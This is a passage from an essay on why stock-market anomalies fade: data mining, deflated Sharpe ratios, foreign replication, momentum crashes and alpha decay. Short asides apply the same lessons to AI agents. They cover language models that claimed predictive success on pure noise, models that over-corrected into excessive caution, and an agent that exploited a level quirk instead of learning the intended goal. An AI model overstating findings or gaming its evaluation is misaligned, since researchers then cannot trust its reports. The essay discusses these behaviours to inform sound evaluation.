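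The luck adjustment does not include the number of strategies tried, so a long search through data full of real patterns can do better than a short search through noise. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) ran such a search in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* to see how much the academic process adds to it.

They started with 242 items, nearly all from company accounts. Any item could be the numerator of a ratio, and 65 that are usually positive could be the denominator. For each pair they computed the plain ratio and the change in the numerator divided by the earlier value of the denominator. Removing duplicates left 29,315 ratios, including odd ones such as the change in receivables divided by the previous year's plant and equipment. They built a long-short strategy from each ratio.

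Then they took 199 published predictors. For each one, they collected every mined strategy with a t-statistic above 2 in absolute value over the same sample period, reversing those that had lost money. This gave roughly 6,000 mined strategies per published predictor. They scaled every strategy to earn 100 basis points a month in-sample and compared average returns after that period. The published predictors earned 53 basis points a month and the mined ones 51.

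Stricter comparisons gave similar results. Chen and colleagues required the mined strategies to have nearly the same t-statistics as the published predictor and similar returns, then removed those whose returns moved with the predictor's. Even famous anomalies had no consistent advantage over the mined strategies. After their original sample periods, book-to-market earned 62 basis points a month against 69 for its mined counterparts, while momentum earned 66 against 48.

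Many economists expected predictors backed by theory to hold up better. Harvey and colleagues wanted a lower threshold for factors derived from theory, and Cochrane's argument implies that rewards for risk should persist. Chen and colleagues read the original papers and sorted the predictors by explanation. The papers attributed 36 predictors to risk and 117 to mispricing, and did not clearly favor either explanation for the other 46. In a regression, the risk-based predictors lost 71% of their return after the original sample period, while the others lost about 42%. The gap is only marginally significant because there are so few risk-based predictors, but there is no sign of the expected advantage.

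Mathematical models didn't help returns last either. The papers supported 25 of the predictors with a formal model, and predictors with more elaborate types of model kept less of their return on average. One predictor, based on companies' real estate holdings, came with a model of the whole economy calibrated to American data. The predictor earned 1 basis point a month from the end of its sample in 2005 until 2022. Only six predictors had models that detailed, so this is weak evidence that rigour reduces later returns.

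Once an investor knows a strategy's past return and t-statistic, a good-sounding rationale should therefore add little to their confidence. A clever theorist can explain almost any pattern after seeing it. Explanations that somebody committed to before looking at the data might be worth more, but the comparison does not test them. The mining also involved some judgement, since accountants record these items for what they reveal about companies.

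Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of data matters by mining data with no economic content. They grouped stocks by the first, second or third letter of their ticker symbols, the short codes that identify shares on an exchange, and formed 3,160 long-short portfolios from pairs of groups. Those with t-statistics above 2 earned about zero after the sample period, as expected if their earlier returns were luck. The accounting ratios did not follow this pattern, even though the search through them was more than nine times as large.

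Mined and published strategies both kept about half of their returns, but this similarity does not mean that the published ones were flukes. In data from 1963 to 1980, the 20 strongest results of the mining all belonged to themes such as investment, share issuance and accruals (profits not yet received in cash), most of which academics documented much later. On average their returns did not decline between 1981 and 2004, whereas returns due to luck would have disappeared after 1980. From 2005 to 2022 they fell to about 40% of the original level.

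The cause of the later decline is harder to establish. The blog post *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (himaginary, 2026) quotes the conclusion of a later version of the paper, which warns that the returns are too noisy to date the decline precisely. Publication and new trading technology therefore both remain possible causes.

### Trading the winners forward

The averages above cover many years after each sample. Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what an investor would do. Each June they ranked all the mined strategies by their average return over the previous 30 years, divided them into fifths, and recorded what each fifth earned over the next year. The bottom fifth had lost the most, so an investor would have reversed those strategies. These are the reversed returns, in basis points a month before trading costs:

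| | Previous 30 years | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Companies weighted equally, all years | 59 | 49 |
| Companies weighted by market value, all years | 38 | 16 |
| Companies weighted equally, 2004–2020 | 60 | 27 |
| Companies weighted by market value, 2004–2020 | 37 | 5 |

The backtests (simulated records on past data) look almost the same in both periods, but the returns that followed them differ. In the recent years, an investor holding mostly large companies would have kept about an eighth of the return. Someone looking only at the 30-year record would have had no warning of this.

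Each fifth contains thousands of strategies, so this is fairly mild selection. If an investor picked the single best backtest, more of its performance would be due to luck.

### Deflating by the length of the search

Traders usually judge a backtest by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation, normally stated per year. For a long-short strategy, multiplying this annual ratio by the square root of the number of years gives roughly the t-statistic. Jegadeesh and Titman's t-statistic of 3.07 over 25 years therefore corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of about 0.61.

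David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado devised the deflated Sharpe ratio to correct for search. It compares the best strategy with a threshold, SR₀, which is the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of N worthless strategies:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and γ (about 0.577) and e (about 2.718) are constants. The bracket approximates the expected highest draw. With N = 200 it gives 2.77, close to the exact 2.75. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then approximately

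Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √years],

with a further adjustment if returns are lopsided or prone to extremes. A value of at least 0.95 is the usual standard for ruling out luck.

The formula needs an accurate count of trials, which researchers rarely keep. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that counts them automatically. A language model assembles trading strategies from a fixed set of tools, and a single program evaluates and logs every one. In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, proposed 100 strategies for large American stocks using data from 2017 to 2021. Including reference strategies, the log held 102 trials.

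The best strategy bet against recent price moves, using trading volume as a second signal. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, which over five years corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.8. That would be very strong evidence if this were the only strategy tried, but the threshold after 102 trials was 1.21. The calculation (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 gives 1.07, which corresponds to a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, below the standard. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it earned 4.7% in total, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%.

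Adjusting for luck leads to a similar warning. For 102 trials the bracket is about 2.54, so a threshold of 1.21 implies that the trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.48. Luck alone would produce about 1/√5 = 0.45 over five years. That leaves a signal share of roughly 0.12 and an expected Sharpe ratio of about 0.2. This is close to the later Sharpe ratio of 0.18, but partly by coincidence, because the 95% interval around 0.18 runs from −0.80 to 1.14.

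A strategy that fails the test can still have value. Gencay also ran five shorter searches of 18 trials each. All five winning strategies failed, with deflated Sharpe ratios between 0.15 and 0.29, but all five made money in 2022–2025, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. Simply holding the stocks achieved 0.60. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2, even before correcting for the number of strategies tried. The agreement between the five runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the same model and data, and three of them produced nearly identical strategies.

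Deflation also corrects only for selection. Gencay planted an extreme case of look-ahead, a strategy that used the next day's returns, and it passed with a perfect score and a Sharpe ratio of 34.7. A log also can't include searches that took place before it began. A language model has read about strategies that other people tried, but their failed attempts are unobserved, like the missing 71% of factors.

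Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, had language models judge their own searches. In each sample, a model received 700 months of simulated returns and eight candidate predictors, and had to decide whether it could forecast better than the historical average. Nothing predicted returns in 110 of the samples, but four models still claimed success in 16% to 44% of these. The false positive rate was 8% for a standard statistical test that corrected for the number of predictors.

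Liu then told three of the models to announce success only if the evidence was significant at the 5% level after counting everything they had tried. False alarms fell to between 0% and 3%, but the models also missed more real predictors. When a weak one was present, Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, GPT-6.1 Terra's from 71% to 15% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 59% to 6%. A standard test strict enough to give 1% false alarms would have detected the weak predictor about 25% of the time, so the two GPT models became far more cautious than the instruction required. A separate program that applies a fixed correction is more predictable than a model told to make the correction itself.

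### Choosing among training runs, prompts and seeds

Agent developers search in the same way. They train an agent several times with different settings or seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), or try many prompts on one language model, and keep whichever scores best. Suppose 50 training runs all produce agents with a true success rate of 60%, and the developer tests each on 100 separate episodes. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and the highest of the 50 is expected to be 2.25 standard errors above average, or about 71%. The agent with that score will succeed on only about 60% of new episodes, though neither the agent nor its environment has changed.

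The luck adjustment also applies here. If the 50 scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, their variance is 49, and sampling error accounts for 24 of that. About half of the variance then reflects real differences between the agents, so the developer should expect the best agent to keep about half of its lead over the average.

Developers can remove this luck by choosing the agent on one set of episodes and testing it once on another. If they choose again after seeing the second result, the second set becomes part of the search. Gencay proposes a similar rule for agents that write code, judging them on hidden tests and allowing for how many candidate solutions they tried on the visible tests, but has tested the approach only on trading.

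Testing on new episodes of the same kind removes only the effect of luck on the scores. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, an agent that had learned to run to the right-hand end would have scored just as well on a thousand new levels with the coin at that end. A developer choosing among 50 agents trained on such levels could correct perfectly for the number of runs and still be unable to tell which, if any, had learned to look for the coin.

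## Testing the strategy in other countries

Testing a strategy in a different setting might reveal that it depends on some peculiarity of the original one, which fresh data from the original setting cannot do. For anomalies, the different setting is usually another country's stock market. Researchers found most anomalies in American data, and a pattern that arose there by luck has no reason to appear in German data. Other countries also have different accounting practices, limits on short selling and investors. A strategy that works despite these differences probably does not depend on something peculiar to the American market.

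Foreign data are not completely new evidence, though, because markets move together. A worldwide recession can hurt the same kinds of companies everywhere, giving an anomaly a bad decade in many countries at once. Suppose an anomaly's returns are equally variable in K countries and have a correlation of ρ between any two of them. The average across the countries is then as precise as an average across

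K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 38 countries and a correlation of 0.3, that is only 3.1. Even a thousand countries would be worth only 3.3.

Still, national markets are not fully integrated. If they were, global models should explain returns about as well as local ones. Hollstein, in *Local, Regional, or Global Asset Pricing?*, tried to explain the returns of 134 anomalies with models built from local, regional or global data. The unexplained returns were on average 1.7 percentage points a year larger with global models than with local ones, and the gap had not closed in the most recent years.

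### 241 anomalies in 39 markets

Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, repeated McLean and Pontiff's before-and-after comparison in 39 stock markets, using data from 1980 to 2015. They collected 241 anomalies from 161 papers, including 80 of McLean and Pontiff's 97. In every country they compared the top and bottom fifths of stocks, leaving out companies worth less than $10 million. They dated the periods by the original studies, so "post-publication" in Germany means the months after the original paper appeared, even if that paper covered only American stocks.

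These are the average long-short returns in basis points a month, with companies weighted equally:

| | In-sample | Post-sample | Post-publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 74 | 47 | 29 |
| Seven other large markets | 48 | 56 | 50 |
| All 38 other markets | 41 | 50 | 52 |

The seven large markets are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. In a regression like McLean and Pontiff's, anomaly returns in the United States fell by 62% after publication, or 66% when companies were weighted by market value. None of the other 38 countries had a reliable decline. China came closest, with a value-weighted drop of 28 basis points (t = −1.74), but its equal-weighted drop was smaller and not significant. In six countries, including Germany and Singapore, equal-weighted returns were significantly higher after publication than in-sample.

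Jacobs and Müller conclude that foreign returns outside the original sample periods were about two thirds as large as American in-sample returns. These foreign returns come from different countries and different years, so luck in the original data cannot have inflated them. But the fraction depends on the weighting. In the seven large markets, post-publication returns were 67% of American in-sample returns when each country counted equally. When Jacobs and Müller merged the stocks into one international portfolio, in which larger markets count for more, the fraction was 54%. Weighting companies by market value as well lowered it to 43%, measured against American returns weighted the same way.

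### From foreign returns to mispricing

Jacobs and Müller infer from these results that anomalies mostly reflect mispricing and that arbitrage caused the decline in American returns. If the original findings were pure luck, foreign returns should be about zero, but they are well above it. If a worldwide change had weakened the anomalies, returns should have fallen abroad too, but they did not. The cause therefore seems specific to the United States, where investors can trade on published research relatively easily. If their trading removed part of the return, that part was probably mispricing, since investors have no reason to trade away a fair reward for risk.

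Jacobs and Müller's estimate of how much luck contributed is weak. They attribute even the post-sample drop in the United States mainly to arbitrage, partly because foreign returns did not fall at the same time. But nobody had selected the foreign returns for being high, so luck had inflated them little. Suppose the true return was 48 basis points everywhere and selection added 26 points of luck to the American in-sample figure. When the sample ended, American returns would have fallen from 74 to 48 and foreign returns would have stayed at 48. The actual post-sample figures were 47 in the United States and 56 in the seven large markets, so luck could account for the entire post-sample drop in the United States.

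Luck does not explain why American returns fell again, from 47 to 29, while foreign returns stayed near 50. On this reading, publication or some other American development removed more than a third of the real return. Jacobs and Müller suggest that American in-sample returns may instead have been higher because researchers mostly looked for characteristics that suited the American market. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this explanation from luck with their data.

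They also point out that the American decline appears with market-value weights, although nearly all the original studies emphasised equal-weighted returns. This slightly weakens the explanation that the original returns were luck, because researchers had less reason to search for high market-value-weighted returns. But both versions hold the same stocks, so a lucky run in one usually shows up in the other.

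Mispricing should be larger where trading is expensive or risky, so trading costs provide better evidence of it. Jacobs and Müller compared anomalies by how much their stocks fluctuate independently of common market movements. In the American in-sample data, anomalies one standard deviation above average on this measure earned 24 basis points a month more than the average anomaly. Luck could explain some of this difference, because a strategy in volatile stocks needs a higher return to reach statistical significance, and journals mostly publish significant results. This selection does not affect returns after publication, when the difference was 11 basis points in the United States and 17 in the seven large markets, so the pattern is unlikely to be only luck.

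### Noise, data and a changing American market

A country can also appear to have no decline because its returns are too noisy to reveal one. Jacobs and Müller's estimates and t-statistics imply a 95% interval for each country's change after publication. In the United Kingdom, the interval runs from a fall of 8 basis points to a rise of 31. British anomalies earned 55 basis points on average, so the interval rules out a 62% decline. Spain's interval, −48 to +31, includes a fall as large as the American one of 45 basis points. Japan's interval, −16 to +23, excludes a fall that large. But Japanese anomalies earned only 22 basis points to begin with, so a 62% decline would have been about 14 basis points and could have gone unnoticed.

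Finding no reliable decline in any of 38 countries therefore falls well short of showing that none occurred. Combining countries gives more precision. For the seven large markets together, the interval is −6 to +23 basis points, which excludes the 29-point fall that a 62% decline would have produced. Noise can hide what happened in a single country such as Spain, but it does not explain the overall difference from the United States, which is 53 points with a t-statistic of about −7.

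Poor data could cause a similar mistake. Errors in early foreign records would weaken the in-sample returns, so if the records later improved, returns might seem stable even as the anomalies faded. Jacobs and Müller therefore repeated the analysis from 1995, when foreign data were more complete, and still found no significant decline abroad. They also restricted the American sample to stocks that the international databases covered, and the results were only slightly weaker.

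The timing of the American decline is harder to explain by publication alone. When Jacobs and Müller added a fixed effect for each calendar month, the decline shrank from 45 basis points to 17, so more than 60% of it was common to published and not-yet-published American anomalies. The same adjustment made little difference in McLean and Pontiff's study, possibly because half of Jacobs and Müller's anomalies were published in 2005 or later. American exchanges had switched to decimal prices by then, so many of the post-publication months came from a market where trading was already cheaper.

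LeCompte's *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade* describes a 2024 paper by Brogaard and colleagues that associates 61% of the decay in 204 American anomalies with increases in liquidity, or how easily investors can trade. The most important increase came with decimal pricing. The comparison with foreign markets cannot separate the effect of liquidity from that of publication, because a change confined to American exchanges would also leave returns in other countries intact. The monthly fixed effects may also remove part of the reaction to research, which will look like a general trend if investors who read about one anomaly go on to discover unpublished ones.

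### Barriers to trading abroad

If investors did react to publication in the United States, something must have stopped them from doing the same elsewhere. Jacobs and Müller suggest short-selling restrictions, currency and political risk, weaker investor protection and the higher cost of obtaining comparable company accounts. After allowing for time effects, returns fell about 15 basis points more after publication in countries where short selling was feasible than in those where it was not. This supports the short-selling explanation, though countries that restrict short selling differ from the others in many ways.

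Company size does not explain the contrast. Among companies larger than the New York Stock Exchange median, which are relatively cheap to trade anywhere, equal-weighted American returns still fell by 66% after publication, while the change in the seven large markets was close to zero. Jacobs and Müller then looked only at anomalies that had earned at least 50 basis points a month in-sample both in the United States and abroad, and whose returns in the two differed by less than 25 basis points. Investors should have had similar reasons to trade on these anomalies in either place.

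Foreign returns did fall in this matched group, but the decline was statistically reliable in only three of twelve versions of the test. The largest fall was among big companies weighted by market value, where returns in the merged international portfolio fell by 39 basis points, from 68. American returns on the same anomalies fell by 67 basis points, which was not significantly different from the foreign decline. The strategies that were easiest to exploit may therefore have decayed abroad as well. But choosing anomalies for their high foreign returns also selects some whose returns were high by chance, so some decline would be likely even if nobody traded on them.

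### How 35% became 82.4%

Jensen et al. tested 153 anomalies, which they call factors, in 93 countries. They report a replication rate, the share of anomalies with statistically significant returns in their data. Two of the three researchers, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Heje Pedersen, have positions at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar strategies. The researchers disclose this in the paper and have published their data and code, so others can check the results.

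Jensen et al. show how Hou and colleagues' rate of 35% changes with each choice they made, still using American data:

| Choice | Replication rate | Anomalies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' test | 35% | 158 of 452 |
| A new data set and way of building portfolios | 55.6% | 85 of 153 |
| Leave out anomalies that were not significant originally | 61.3% | 73 of 119 |
| Test alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% | 98 of 119 |
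| Correct for the number of tests | 75.6% | 90 of 119 |
| Use a Bayesian model instead of that correction | 82.4% | 98 of 119 |

The first increase combines the effects of many changes. Jensen et al. used a longer sample, compared the top and bottom thirds of stocks instead of tenths, and limited the weight of the largest companies. They also counted each characteristic once, with a one-month holding period, whereas Hou and colleagues had treated holding periods of one, six and twelve months as separate anomalies. They then dropped 34 anomalies whose original papers had found no significant alpha or had not studied returns. Dropping them is reasonable if the aim is to check published claims, since nobody had claimed these strategies worked.

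Switching from raw returns to alpha gives the largest increase after that, making 25 more anomalies significant without any new data. For example, a strategy might buy stocks with low market exposure and short those with high exposure. When the market rises, its short positions lose more than its long positions gain, so the raw return can be close to zero even if the stocks bought are underpriced for their risk. Theory predicts this result, but a test of raw returns would count it as a failure. Alpha is the better measure of whether an anomaly exists, but to earn it, an investor has to offset the strategy's market exposure with another position.

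Harvey and colleagues used this correction for multiple tests to limit false discoveries. It raises the required t-statistic to about 2.7 and removes eight anomalies. Jensen et al. consider it too strict because it treats each anomaly separately and ignores evidence from similar anomalies.

### Borrowing strength from other markets

Their alternative begins with the assumption that an anomaly's true alpha comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If its monthly returns have a standard deviation of σ after removing market exposure, and there are T months of data, the best estimate of its true alpha is

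κ × measured alpha, where κ = 1 / (1 + σ²/(τ²T)).

Chen and Welch used the same kind of luck adjustment, and κ corresponds to their signal share. Jensen et al. obtain a κ of about 0.9 for an average in-sample period of 35 years, while Chen and Welch found 0.08 for larger companies from 2006 onwards. Chen and Welch's shorter period explains little of the gap, because Jensen et al.'s assumptions would still give 0.83 with 20 years of data. The gap arises mainly because true alphas appear much more spread out in Jensen et al.'s data, which include earlier decades and the months of data in which researchers discovered the anomalies.

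Data from a second country can make the estimate more precise. If an anomaly has the same true alpha in two countries, with equally noisy returns and a correlation of ρ between them, the best estimate is the average of the two measured alphas multiplied by

1 / (1 + [σ²/(τ²T)] × (1 + ρ)/2).

Suppose an anomaly has a measured alpha of 10% a year at home and σ²/(τ²T) is 1, so the data and the initial assumption of zero carry equal weight. Home data alone give an estimate of 5%. If the foreign alpha is also 10%, the estimate rises to 6.7% when the two markets are uncorrelated, but only to 5.7% when their correlation is 0.5. With perfect correlation, the estimate stays at 5% because the foreign returns add no information. If the foreign alpha is zero and the markets are uncorrelated, the estimate falls to 3.3% in both countries.

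Alpha is unlikely to be identical everywhere, so the full model is hierarchical and divides each alpha into parts shared at different levels. One part is common to a theme such as value or momentum, another to a specific characteristic across all regions, and the last applies to that characteristic in one region. Jensen et al. grouped the anomalies into 13 themes according to how closely their returns moved together. The spread of the measured alphas determines how much the model relies on each level. In their joint estimate for the United States, other developed markets and emerging markets, the standard deviation is 0.30% a month for the theme part, 0.10% for the characteristic part and 0.19% for the regional part. Themes therefore account for most of the variation, and when an anomaly has only a short record in one country, the records of related anomalies considerably improve the estimate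 of its alpha.

Foreign data can also count against an anomaly. Using American data alone, the model estimates an alpha of 0.22% a month for the annual change in companies' book value, with a standard error of 0.095%. Adding foreign data lowers the estimate to 0.13% and the standard error to 0.077%. The estimate is more precise but no longer significant, because the strategy did worse abroad.

Borrowing strength assumes that the groups are meaningful. If a worthless strategy happens to resemble several good ones, the model will overestimate its alpha. To check whether their method accepts too many anomalies, Jensen et al. looked at those that it accepted but the stricter correction rejected, using only returns from after the original samples. These anomalies had an average alpha of 35 basis points a month in the United States (t = 5.1), 24 in other developed markets and 27 in emerging markets.

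### Existing and paying are different claims

Jensen et al. found a replication rate of 82.4%, even though the average alpha in their American data fell 47%, from 49 basis points a month in-sample to 26 afterwards. These results are compatible because they count an anomaly as replicated if its alpha is reliably above zero over its whole record, including the original sample, so an anomaly that earned a great deal until 1995 and nothing since can pass.

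The results are less favourable when individual anomalies are compared. If luck had inflated in-sample results only as much as the Bayesian model expects, an anomaly with 10 basis points more in-sample alpha should have had about 9 more after the sample. The actual difference was 2.6. Jensen et al. treat the clearly positive relationship as evidence against pure data mining, but accept that some data mining or arbitrage may have affected the strongest anomalies.

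The worldwide replication rate is also 82.4%, but it is only partly a foreign test, because countries are weighted by total market value and the United States therefore counts heavily. Without the Bayesian model or any correction for multiple tests, fewer anomalies are significant abroad than in the United States. Jensen et al. attribute this mainly to shorter foreign records, because the alphas are similar in size.

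Hollstein (2022), in *The world of anomalies*, tested 124 anomalies and reached a much more pessimistic result. Many American findings held up abroad when every company had equal weight, but tiny companies dominated those portfolios, and investors could put very little money into such companies. After he limited their influence and corrected for multiple tests, only 15 anomalies (12%) had significant returns across the world outside the United States. Value strategies did best.

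An earlier draft of that paper used 132 anomalies and data from 1990 to 2017. According to Alpha Architect's *International tests of anomalies*, 74 of them were significant worldwide when stocks were weighted equally, but only 40 when they were weighted by market value. The average return, ignoring its sign, fell much less, from 6.5% to 5.2% a year. The number of significant anomalies can drop sharply when many are close to the significance threshold, so the drop from 74 to 40 does not mean that 34 anomalies exist only in tiny companies.

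Company size matters less for Jensen et al.'s replication rate, which is 77% among the largest fifth of American companies. But they test whether alpha is above zero, so alpha can shrink a lot without lowering the rate. Chen and Welch found that leaving out the smallest American companies lowered the median return from 48 basis points to 26 in data through 2005. From 2006 onwards, the median for the remaining companies was 7 basis points. A fund manager with large sums to invest can therefore reasonably call most of these anomalies useless, even if an economist can reasonably call them real.

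Researchers who assemble large collections also choose which anomalies to include. In *Anomalies Abroad*, Lu, Stambaugh and Yuan (2018) limited this choice by fixing a list of nine anomalies before testing them in five countries, so they could not pick the best foreign results afterwards. Jacobs and Müller count the paper among those that conclude anomalies are largely real. But the nine may not be typical, which is also a concern with Baltussen and colleagues' handful of famous anomalies.

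An anomaly can fail abroad for reasons other than luck in the original data. *Does financial integration impact performance of equity anomalies?* (2022) divides 25 markets by how closely they are connected to world finance. Recent winners kept outperforming in highly integrated markets, but many weakly integrated markets had mild reversals, so a momentum investor would have tended to lose money there. Momentum has too long a record elsewhere to dismiss as luck on that evidence, and it may depend on conditions that those markets lack.

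### What a second environment can tell an agent's developers

For an agent, an environment built by other people, such as a different simulator or another company's customer records, is the equivalent of a foreign market. An agent that did well by memorising its training levels should fail there, so success is good evidence that its earlier results were not luck. The evidence is weaker if the two environments share a peculiarity, such as a coin always at the right-hand end, just as testing a strategy in a second market adds little evidence if the two markets are highly correlated. An agent may also change its behaviour in a new environment, whereas a rule for sorting stocks follows the same steps in every country.

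Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a strategy will keep working in an environment that reacts to it. After publication, anomalies still earned about 50 basis points a month in the seven large foreign markets. They earned only 29 in the United States, so a prediction based on the foreign returns would have been about 70% too high. The foreign returns did not predict the American decline, whether investors or cheaper trading caused it.

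A spam filter could fail in the same way. It might do very well in a test on old messages from a company whose mail it had never processed, but the senders of those messages had never encountered the filter. Once many companies install it, senders have a reason to find out which wording gets through.

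## Separating a changed market from a reaction to the strategy

Leaving luck aside, an anomaly stops paying in its home market either because the market has changed for everyone or because investors have started to trade on it. The falling return looks the same in both cases. Chen and Welch show how far returns have fallen. They calculated the median long-short return of about 200 anomalies through 2005 and from 2006 on, first with all American stocks and then with only the larger ones, roughly the 3,000 biggest. The table gives the medians in basis points a month, with the share of anomalies that had positive returns in brackets:

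| | All stocks | Larger stocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 (99%) | 26 (92%) |
| From 2006 | 19 (80%) | 7 (67%) |

Leaving out the smaller companies roughly halves the median in the earlier period, and moving to the later period cuts the all-stock median by 60%. Doing both cuts the earlier all-stock median by about 85%.

Decimal prices made trading much cheaper shortly before the dividing date. When exchanges quoted prices in sixteenths of a dollar, the gap between the buying and selling price of a $20 share was at least 6.25 cents, or 31 basis points. With prices in cents, the gap could shrink to one cent, or 5 basis points. Computers then took over much of the quoting and order placement, which made trading even cheaper.

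Chen and Welch conclude that investors have largely traded the anomalies away in larger stocks. A calendar split can't establish that, because it mixes the effects of publication and technology. By 2006, momentum had been in print for 13 years and trading had become much cheaper, so its later returns reflect both changes. But nine of the ten best performers among larger stocks after 2005 come from papers published in 2006 or later. Investors had less time to react to those papers, but some of the papers may have used post-2005 data, in which case luck inflates the returns. The count is only suggestive, since many of the weaker anomalies may be equally recent.

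Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, who mined the 29,315 accounting ratios, tried to separate the effect of the calendar date from the effect of a sample ending. Before they accounted for the date, predictors that the original papers did not attribute to risk lost about 42 of every 100 basis points they had earned in-sample. When they added a term for all months after 2004, the post-sample change became +0.7 basis points, and returns after 2004 were 60 basis points lower. On these estimates, a predictor whose sample ended in 1985 kept earning its full return for almost twenty years, then lost more than half of it at the same time as the others.

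That favours a common change over a separate reaction to each paper. But the post-sample estimate has a standard error of 14.5 points, so the data are also consistent with a 25% decline before 2005. Investors may have read the papers years earlier and waited until trading was cheap enough to act on them. When McLean and Pontiff compared published and not-yet-published anomalies within the same month, most of their publication effect remained.

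### Momentum crashes

A market can also change abruptly and then change back, so a strategy with a high average return over many decades can still ruin anyone who holds it at the wrong time. Daniel and Moskowitz (2016), in *Momentum crashes*, found this for momentum. In their American data from 1927 to early 2013, the tenth of stocks with the highest returns over the past year went on to beat the tenth with the lowest by an average of 17.9% a year. But the strategy of buying the first group and shorting the second lost 61% in July 1932 and another 74% in August. Someone who started July with $100 would have had about $10 left, and would have needed 14 years at a steady 17.9% a year to get back to $100.

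The losses came from the past losers, which the strategy sold short. Over those two months, past losers rose by 232% and past winners by 32%. From March to May 2009, losers rose by 163% and winners by 8%. The market was rising in all fifteen of the strategy's worst months, and fourteen of those months followed a two-year fall in the market.

Momentum's market exposure explains much of this. After a long fall, the worst losers are mostly stocks that move strongly with the market, and the winners are stocks that barely follow it. Daniel and Moskowitz found that the losers' slope on the market could rise above 3 and the winners' could drop below 0.5. Buying the winners and shorting the losers is then a large bet against the market, with a slope of about −2.5, so it loses around 25% when the market rebounds 10%.

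This was not visible in Jegadeesh and Titman's average slope of −0.08. In Daniel and Moskowitz's data, the slope was also close to zero except in the 183 of 1,035 months that followed a two-year market fall. In those months, it averaged −0.70 when the market fell and −1.51 when the market rose. The strategy therefore gained about 14% when the market fell 20%, but lost about 30% when the market rose 20%. One possible reason is that many of the losers were deeply in debt. Shares in a company close to bankruptcy have little value to lose, but they can multiply in price if the company survives. Debt can't be the whole explanation, because momentum strategies in currencies and commodities have the same lopsided losses.

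When Daniel and Moskowitz offset the exposure using only past returns to measure it, the hedged strategy did worse than plain momentum in the 1930s and no better over the whole period. An earlier study by Grundy and Martin had found that hedging greatly improved momentum's record before the Second World War, but they measured each month's exposure partly from returns in the following months, which investors could not yet have known. Daniel and Moskowitz had more success changing the size of the position. They held less momentum when its forecast return was low or its forecast volatility was high, and this more than doubled its Sharpe ratio.

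Seven of momentum's fifteen worst months fell in the 1930s, so readers of the momentum research can't have caused those early crashes. Only one of the fifteen, January 1974, fell between October 1939 and December 2000, and it was the mildest. Jegadeesh and Titman's sample therefore contained almost no evidence about the conditions in which momentum fails, even though it covered 25 years, from 1965 to 1989.

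The crash of 2009, rather than competition among investors, could also account for a good part of the disappearance of momentum profits in Chen and Welch's results. Their 17 momentum strategies earned an average of only 1 basis point a month in larger stocks after 2005. Daniel and Moskowitz's version lost a total of 118 percentage points in March, April and August 2009, as the market rebounded. Spread over twenty years, that loss lowers the average by 49 basis points a month. Chen and Welch's versions probably lost less.

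### How competition shrinks a return

A reaction to the strategy should reduce its return more gradually than a changed market would, and should stop before the return reaches zero. Consider an anomaly that earns 58 basis points a month, the in-sample average in McLean and Pontiff's study, and costs 20 to trade. The first investors to learn of it make 38 points after costs. Their trading moves prices, which reduces the return for later investors. Once the return falls to 20, nobody gains by putting in more money. A researcher who ignores trading costs will then find that the anomaly has lost 66% of its return but still earns a positive one.

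The same record could arise without anyone trading on the anomaly. If companies began to publish clearer accounts, investors might make smaller mistakes, and the return could drift from 58 to 20. The two causes can also combine. If new technology lowers the trading cost from 20 to 8, investors who have known about the anomaly for years have a reason to trade again and push the return down to 8. A researcher could fairly attribute this last drop to technological change or to a delayed reaction.

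Returns after trading costs give some support to the competitive account. Chen and Welch cite earlier work by Chen and Velikov, who found that 204 anomalies earned an average of −1 basis point a month after costs from 2006 on, or about 4 basis points with cheaper trading methods. Competition should reduce returns after costs to roughly zero, whereas a decline for unrelated reasons could have stopped at any level. Even with an average near zero, some anomalies may remain profitable and others may not be worth trading.

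Investors' reaction to a strategy can raise its returns before lowering them. *Understanding Alpha Decay* (Pénasse, 2022) studies measured returns while an anomaly is becoming widely known. Suppose the favoured stocks in the example are due to outperform the others by 58 points in each of the next 12 months, or 696 in total. If investors bid prices up until only 20 points a month remain, or 240 in total, those who already hold the strategy gain the other 456 points early. If the adjustment takes a year, this gain adds 38 points a month. If the underlying return also falls evenly from 58 to 20 over that year, it averages 39, so the strategy earns about 77 points a month during the adjustment and 20 afterwards.

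An analyst who sees the figure of 77 could easily conclude that the anomaly has survived publication. Pénasse estimates that for the most commonly studied anomalies, measured alpha differs from true alpha by about 1.4% a year, or about 12 basis points a month. That is a large error compared with Chen and Welch's later median of 19. This error may also help explain why McLean and Pontiff saw no further drop in the first two years after publication. The University of Luxembourg's *Understanding Alpha Decay with Prof. Julien Pénasse* (2022) gives the same warning about newly popular products, such as funds that select companies on environmental and social grounds, whose early returns may be artificially high.

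However, a temporary gain does not prove that investors reacted to research. If investors became more willing to bear a certain risk, they would also bid up the stocks that carry it and earn lower returns on them afterwards.

### Models that change their own data

Economists know a general version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after an argument that Robert Lucas published in 1976. A forecasting model of the economy has the form

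yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, b(λ), eₜ),

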